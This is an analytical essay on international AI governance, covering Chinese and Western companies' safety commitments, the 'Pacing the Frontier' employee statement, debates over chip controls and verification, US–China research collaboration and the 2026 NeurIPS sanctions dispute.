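In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. The alliance has its secretariat at the industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about their systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew attention to these promises, according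 to *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), a China Daily report on a seminar in Washington.

The companies' promises mainly concern what each company does at home. A company can keep all of them without talking to anyone abroad, so they are better evidence of interest in safety than of interest in international cooperation.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish policies for severe risks, and in extreme cases not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risks below a set level. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China. The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

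Under the Seoul promise, companies had until February 2025 to publish a frontier AI safety policy. By August 2025 only 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The 12 did not include Mistral or any Chinese company.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Policy published by August 2025 | EU code of practice, August 2025 | Chinese industry commitments |
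|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tencent | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | Yes |

The EU's code is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with a binding law, so it comes closest to a commitment that a foreign authority can enforce. American companies mostly signed because they sell in Europe, which shows respect for European regulators more than enthusiasm for global governance. Still, several American labs already answer to a foreign authority for some of their safety work.

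Zhipu is the only company in the table with a "yes" in both the Seoul and Chinese columns. Eight months after Zhipu signed in Seoul, the US government put it on an export blacklist, saying its research helped China's military modernise. Zhipu disputed this. The US government may have had good grounds, but other Chinese companies could easily conclude that signing international commitments brings them no goodwill.

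### Chinese companies' silence

Chinese developers have said much less about international agreements than American developers have. Alibaba and Tencent are among the founders of the World Internet Conference and contributed to its proposed global framework. In a September 2025 speech about technology and investment, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the company's ultimate goal. In November, speaking mainly about jobs, senior DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli told a conference in Wuzhen that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society and that technology companies should warn the public about it.

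Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Tencent do not seem to have published positions on Amodei's plan or on the limits Altman and Brockman proposed. The Chinese responses came from state newspapers, the foreign ministry and scholars.

This silence is weak evidence of what the Chinese companies think. They may favour an agreement, oppose it or not have thought about it. Altman can publish a proposal for global limits and discuss it with the president afterwards, but a Chinese executive who did the same would be making foreign policy without permission, and possibly contradicting a national plan to spread AI through the economy. DeepSeek's leaders also rarely speak in public about anything.

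### What frontier AI staff asked Washington to do

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that no company or country could safely slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those tools.

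akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of 1,134 signatories that evening. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, which leaves only 18 for all other companies. Those 18 included staff of Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon, and one anonymous employee of Mistral. Hardly any signatories can have worked for a Chinese company, which is not surprising. An engineer at Alibaba could hardly petition Washington.

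The signatories were a minority even at the American companies. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's had signed. Some of the others may not have seen the statement by then, and the total later passed 1,300 signatures. Senior people signed at a higher rate, including Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, so their staff ran little risk by signing. Even so, nearly a quarter of those on the first list chose to stay anonymous.

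The AI workers who signed the statement asked for the option to slow down, but they did not ask for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories and said that they did not want a pause. Asking only for the option made it easier for people who disagree about the danger to sign together, but it is also why Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement "softpedaling". The statement is good evidence that many people who build frontier AI support preparing for cooperation, but signing it did not require any of them to slow down.

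The statement doesn't name China, but some signatories did in their comments. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, didn't think a global system was necessary at first: "The U.S. and China seem like all you'd need to begin with." Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at the labs in both countries saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Alex Zhao of OpenAI expected agreement among American labs to be fairly easy and saw an arms race with China as the much bigger threat.

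Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wrote the fullest argument. She argued that pacing must be international because "no single lab or country can pace a frontier everyone else is racing ...". She added that it must also be measurable, and that governments cannot invent the measurements in the middle of a crisis. She strongly supports building the means to cooperate but has not decided whether to use them, and she called pacing itself a "potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary.

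### Does a lead have to come first?

Amodei and others argue that the US should extend its lead before it relies on an agreement. Nobody can yet verify what a rival is doing inside its data centres, so China might cheat. If the US is far enough ahead, it can discover the cheating and still recover. A lead also gives China a reason to bargain, and the US and its allies control the best chips, which they can withhold. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, makes a similar argument. It recommends extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations, along with work on diplomacy and verification technology.

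In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the US to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. His argument shows a weakness in Amodei's, because a threat works as leverage only if the other side can avoid it by agreeing. If Washington would keep its chip controls after a safety deal, as "holding the line" suggests, China gains nothing on chips by signing one. It might still sign a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, which serves its own interests, but probably not a speed limit on AI development.

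Critics reply that talk of a race makes cooperation harder. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese national race to superintelligence, and that American leaders who insist there is one may bring it about. The Wire China also described China's strategy as long-term development. This view fits the Chinese government's policy in 2025 better than it fits Chinese companies. DeepSeek has long said that it wants to build human-level AI, and Eddie Wu announced Alibaba's goal of superintelligence ten days after The Wire China's article.

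Harsh language about China may make cooperation less likely even if it is accurate. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but acknowledges that it did not test the leaders who would negotiate.

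The New Indian Express uses a model of a two-player race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In the situation closest to Amodei's fears, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, greater fear of a catastrophe makes the follower stop sprinting, but having fewer chips does not.

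Chip controls look more effective in a simpler calculation. Suppose the US has paused, and Chinese leaders value winning at 100 points and count a catastrophe as a loss of 500. If they race, they expect a 40% chance of winning and a 5% chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 40 − 25 = 15 points, so they race. If chip controls halve their chance of winning, racing is worth 20 − 25 = −5 points, and they stop. They would also stop if persuaded that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, since racing would then be worth 40 − 50 = −10 points.

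But the controls may also convince Chinese leaders that the US intends to dominate China, which would make winning more valuable to them. If the value of winning rises from 100 points to 150, racing under chip controls is worth 30 − 25 = 5, and they race again. Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about which effect is bigger. Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" has, if anything, raised the value Beijing places on winning.

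Verification is a problem for both sides of this argument. Amodei cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a model for a speed limit, but the New Indian Express points out that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hard to detect from a distance. By the same logic, the first AI agreements would cover things that both countries can observe, such as released models, and neither country needs a large lead to begin with those.

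### Who profits from which position

Anthropic's rivals and critics can easily attribute Amodei's change of mind to commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to go public. Limits would make it harder for others to catch up, and a crackdown on distillation would hurt the cheap Chinese models that compete with Anthropic's. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua linked Amodei's position to this competition, according to CoinGape. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but does not want the industry to regulate itself.

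Altman and Musk endorsed the plan, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because they had little reason to protect Anthropic's lead over their own companies. But all three companies would benefit from a plan that kept Chinese developers behind.

OpenAI's lobbying also fits poorly with its proposals. In April 2026, the company published ideas for regulating AI. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of them but pointed to OpenAI executives' work with Leading the Future, a political fund that backs industry-friendly policies, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported. OpenAI has since stopped supporting chip controls, according to thezvi. That removes one obstacle to a deal with China, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for doing it.

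Companies that oppose restrictions have their own interests. Nvidia earns money from every chip it is allowed to sell to China. Meta has built much of its reputation among developers on open models, and Microsoft sells access to other companies' models through its cloud.

Chinese developers would gain from cooperation that came with fewer export controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Open-weight releases also win Chinese companies users abroad who might not trust a service run from China. If Alibaba or DeepSeek called for openness and an end to technology barriers, they would be asking for what their businesses need, as Anthropic does when it asks for limits on distillation. In London, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang backed delaying the release of a dangerous open-weight model. Support for such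 a delay would be far more persuasive coming from either company.

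## Joint research and its limits

A joint research project takes months of work and some trust in the other team, so it is a useful check on what experts and companies say about cooperation. But people also work together for reasons unrelated to governance, and those projects are not evidence that they want governments to reach agreements. A professor in California may keep writing papers with a former student who now works in Shanghai. Microsoft opened a laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and a team there introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical to train.

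A lack of joint work is just as hard to interpret, because researchers who want to collaborate may fail to get a visa or a grant.

### Who writes safety papers with Americans

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks at the foreign co-authors of AI safety researchers in the United States. China overtook the UK as the most common partner country in 2017 and has remained first. However, a large majority of the American papers have no foreign co-author.

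The team took its figures from the Country Activity Tracker, a database from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, so the database's rules determine which papers count as safety research. A broad rule would include, for example, work on helping image classifiers recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, which researchers can do without any interest in treaties.

Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT and the US introduced broad controls on AI chip exports to China. They also count a paper with American, Chinese and British authors once for China and once for the UK, so adding up the countries' shares would overstate how many papers have a foreign co-author.

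China's first place may partly reflect its size. Suppose China has 1,000 safety researchers and the UK has 200, and that Americans write 50 papers a year with colleagues in China and 30 with colleagues in the UK. China comes first, but British researchers write three times as many joint papers per person.

In AI research as a whole, the share of papers with both Chinese and American authors has fallen in recent years. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

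The share of papers written jointly can fall even if the amount of joint work stays the same. If researchers write 1,000 joint papers out of 20,000 in one year and 1,000 out of 40,000 a few years later, the share halves. Chinese output has grown quickly enough for this to matter. Authors based in China led 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the 2020 figure. But growth is probably not the whole explanation. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any, collaborations" between the two countries.

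In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li argues that joint research on AI governance intensified after Donald Trump returned to office, even as official cooperation broke down. Li's evidence consists mainly of expert dialogues, glossaries and joint statements, not technical papers. Li and Zhang could both be right, because a few dozen well-connected people can meet more often while thousands of others write fewer papers together. This is consistent with the launch of a research network in 2025 whose first chairs were Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (AIR Net, 2025), who had already worked together for years.

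### What rivals can safely share

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. This made chatbots both safer and far more useful. A government that believes it is ahead may not want to help a rival with such a technique.

Bucknall and colleagues rated four kinds of joint work by how much they might speed up AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

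| Joint work | Speeds up AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

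Protocols do best because the participants mostly write down what they all already know. Two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, for example, without describing any of their models. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have sometimes used standards to favour their own industries.

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. A country checking another's claim learns little if the check only confirms what the developer has already declared. But inspectors in a data centre might notice how its security works. A country that helped to build the checking tool could also hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

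Evaluations are riskier because the methods testers use to draw out a model's best performance can also improve the model. Researchers found, for instance, that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since built this instruction into their products. Tests for bioweapons or cyberattacks may also contain expert knowledge that a government wants to keep secret. A test of whether a model repeats false rumours has neither problem.

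Shared infrastructure is a worry because computers bought for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Software for running tests is much less sensitive, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used the British institute's.

If the ratings are right, the official US–China talks should cover shared definitions and general procedures before the two governments compare actual tests. But Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four kinds of work, and the safest kind may not be the most useful.

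They do give a historical example of sharing that was both safe and useful. In the early 1960s, the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. An accident on either side could have started a war, so sharing the designs made the US safer too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

The ratings are the judgement of 22 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese institution. Chinese experts might consider verification more dangerous, because some proposals would build checking mechanisms into AI chips, and American companies design the best chips. A joint team would have been better able to find out whether Chinese experts see it that way.

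### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the largest joint work on the subject. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it creates and how people can manage them. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which is the second.

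Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the European Union and the United Nations, nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel "provided technical feedback only", and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. The writers had full discretion over the text and used reviewers' comments as they saw fit. They say the report may not represent the views of any individual contributor or of the governments that supported it.

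China's nomination shows that its government was willing to have an expert comment on a report whose secretariat is partly in a British government institute, which takes some effort and goodwill. The nomination doesn't show that the government agrees with the report's findings, let alone that it would accept limits on Chinese companies.

The contributor lists also show that American experts and companies were willing to take part even though their government is not on the panel's list. The US had taken part in the interim report of 2024, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Many of the writers work at American universities such as Stanford and Harvard, and the industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

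The Chinese government took part, but few Chinese experts did. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. No other writer lists a Chinese institution, and no Chinese company is among the industry reviewers. The low numbers could reflect whom the organisers knew and invited as much as who was willing, so they are weak evidence of reluctance in China.

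### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, a sentence in the NeurIPS conference handbook showed how easily sanctions can disrupt scientific exchange. NeurIPS is one of the two conferences whose authors Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019. A non-profit foundation registered in California runs it, so US law applies wherever the conference meets. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reports that none of the foundation's listed board members in 2025 came from an institution in mainland China. But according to The Wire China, Chinese researchers presented more papers at the conference that year than Americans did.

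On 23 March, the foundation published the handbook for its 2026 conference. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* quotes the original text, which said that US law prohibits providing "services", including peer review and publishing, to people who represent sanctioned institutions. According to the handbook, NeurIPS therefore could not accept papers from those institutions. The handbook linked to a search tool that covers several US sanctions lists.

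Americans may do almost no business with anyone on the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), but a separate list, which includes Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, only restricts trading in the companies' securities. The tool covered both lists, so the handbook appeared to exclude Huawei's researchers although the law did not require it. An AI-generated summary in Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly put Huawei and SMIC on the SDN list, which would have made their exclusion compulsory.

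On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting to and reviewing for NeurIPS, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation announced a similar boycott the next day, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*.

NeurIPS apologised on 27 March. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said the link had covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The revised rule, in *Institutional Eligibility*, still excludes SDNs and anyone the organisers reasonably believe to represent or be affiliated with one. Global Times counts 873 Chinese entities on the SDN list. The rule now accepts people and institutions that the US government classes as "Non-SDN", so Huawei can take part again.

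The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for scientific societies, announced its own measures. CAST's *Statement* (2026) said it would stop accepting applications for funds to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would no longer count papers from the conference as representative achievements when scientists applied for its projects. The measures did not ban Chinese scientists from submitting papers. CAST also said it would recognise a paper's academic influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it fairly. It offered the travel money for domestic conferences and for international ones that respect Chinese scholars. Three weeks later, CAST had not withdrawn the measures, according to The Wire China.

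Some researchers outside China also objected to the original rule. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois declined to review for NeurIPS for the first time since 2020, according to Caixin Global. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory near New York, called the policy "pointless and self-destructive" in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, also refused to review, although the rule did not affect her. Reviewing is unpaid, so these researchers gave up little by refusing, but they acted on behalf of excluded colleagues.

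Chinese researchers had more to lose. One who had helped run the reviewing in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers for fear that doing so would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Researchers who stay away for that reason may still want to work with Americans. The boycott was also not total, since NeurIPS lists Yisen Wang of Peking University among this year's organisers. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, and the number of papers from China will be better evidence than the societies' statements of how many people joined the boycott.

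### The Chinese societies' initiative

On 13 April, two and a half weeks after the apology, 16 societies affiliated with CAST published an initiative on AI governance. They included societies for automation, electronics, computer science and AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026).

In the initiative, the societies call for joint research on safety, including the risks that AI could escape human control or copy itself. They want countries to recognise one another's standards and to create an international AI institution under the United Nations. They also oppose "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'". They don't mention NeurIPS, but their members very likely saw the connection.

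All the societies behind the initiative are Chinese, although its title includes the word "Global". CAST organised the drafting, and most of the requests match government policy, so the text is weak evidence of what individual members want. The passage on loss of control is more informative, because the societies published it three months before Xi Jinping spoke about the same danger in Shanghai, and they presented the danger as a subject for research with foreigners.

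Within three weeks, CAST cut funding for one international conference and called for more international research. These positions are compatible if CAST, like Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, objects to American control over the terms of cooperation.

### Preference, restrictions and fear

Much of the low collaboration on AI safety probably comes from researchers' tendency to write papers with close colleagues, not from anything to do with China. Most American safety papers also lack a British or Canadian co-author, although American researchers face few legal obstacles to working with either country. Researchers' choice of co-authors is therefore weak evidence of whether they want their governments to cooperate.

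Restrictions probably explain more of the decline since 2019. The US has limited joint research with Chinese organisations, especially on advanced AI. The China Initiative, an American programme against economic espionage that began in 2018, ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage, according to The Wire China. The programme has ended, but researchers remain cautious. Ren said people worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university, whose research is all public, said "everyone tends to overreact" to stay safe.

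Unclear law makes this worse, because nobody wants to be the test case. No court has decided whether peer review counts as a prohibited service, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. In 2019 the IEEE, an engineering society, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers until the US Commerce Department clarified that its export rules allowed them to. The Treasury hasn't issued a similar clarification for its sanctions. A short notice from the Treasury could therefore remove some of the caution without a change in the law.

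Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* ("A look back at IJCAI 2026") reports that Chinese researchers submitted more papers than those from any other country to IJCAI, another large AI conference, held in August 2026, but that many could not attend. Visas seem to have kept them away. The China Computer Federation had lowered the conference's ranking, but this did not reduce Chinese submissions. That is fairly good evidence that Chinese researchers want to take part in international science, even when it earns them less credit at home.

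Cooperation also depends on funding, which comes from different sources for senior experts and students. China Focus notes that private foundations pay for many of the dialogues between senior experts. Doctoral students in China who need travel grants depend much more on bodies such as CAST.

Some of the distance between Chinese and Western researchers is voluntary, though it is partly a reaction to political pressure and American law. According to China Focus, Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is expressing an independent view or an official one, and this limits which projects they will consider. After the NeurIPS dispute, Chinese scientific bodies met the organisers of domestic conferences to discuss making those conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated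 by others".

Comparing countries could help show whether researchers collaborate less by choice or because of restrictions. If Chinese researchers' joint work with Germans had held up since 2019 while their work with Americans declined, the decline would be unlikely to reflect a general loss of interest in foreign partners and more likely to reflect American rules and the fear of breaking them. On the present evidence, habit explains most of the low level of collaboration, and restrictions and fear explain much of the decline. Hardly any of the evidence shows that researchers in China or the United States oppose cooperation.
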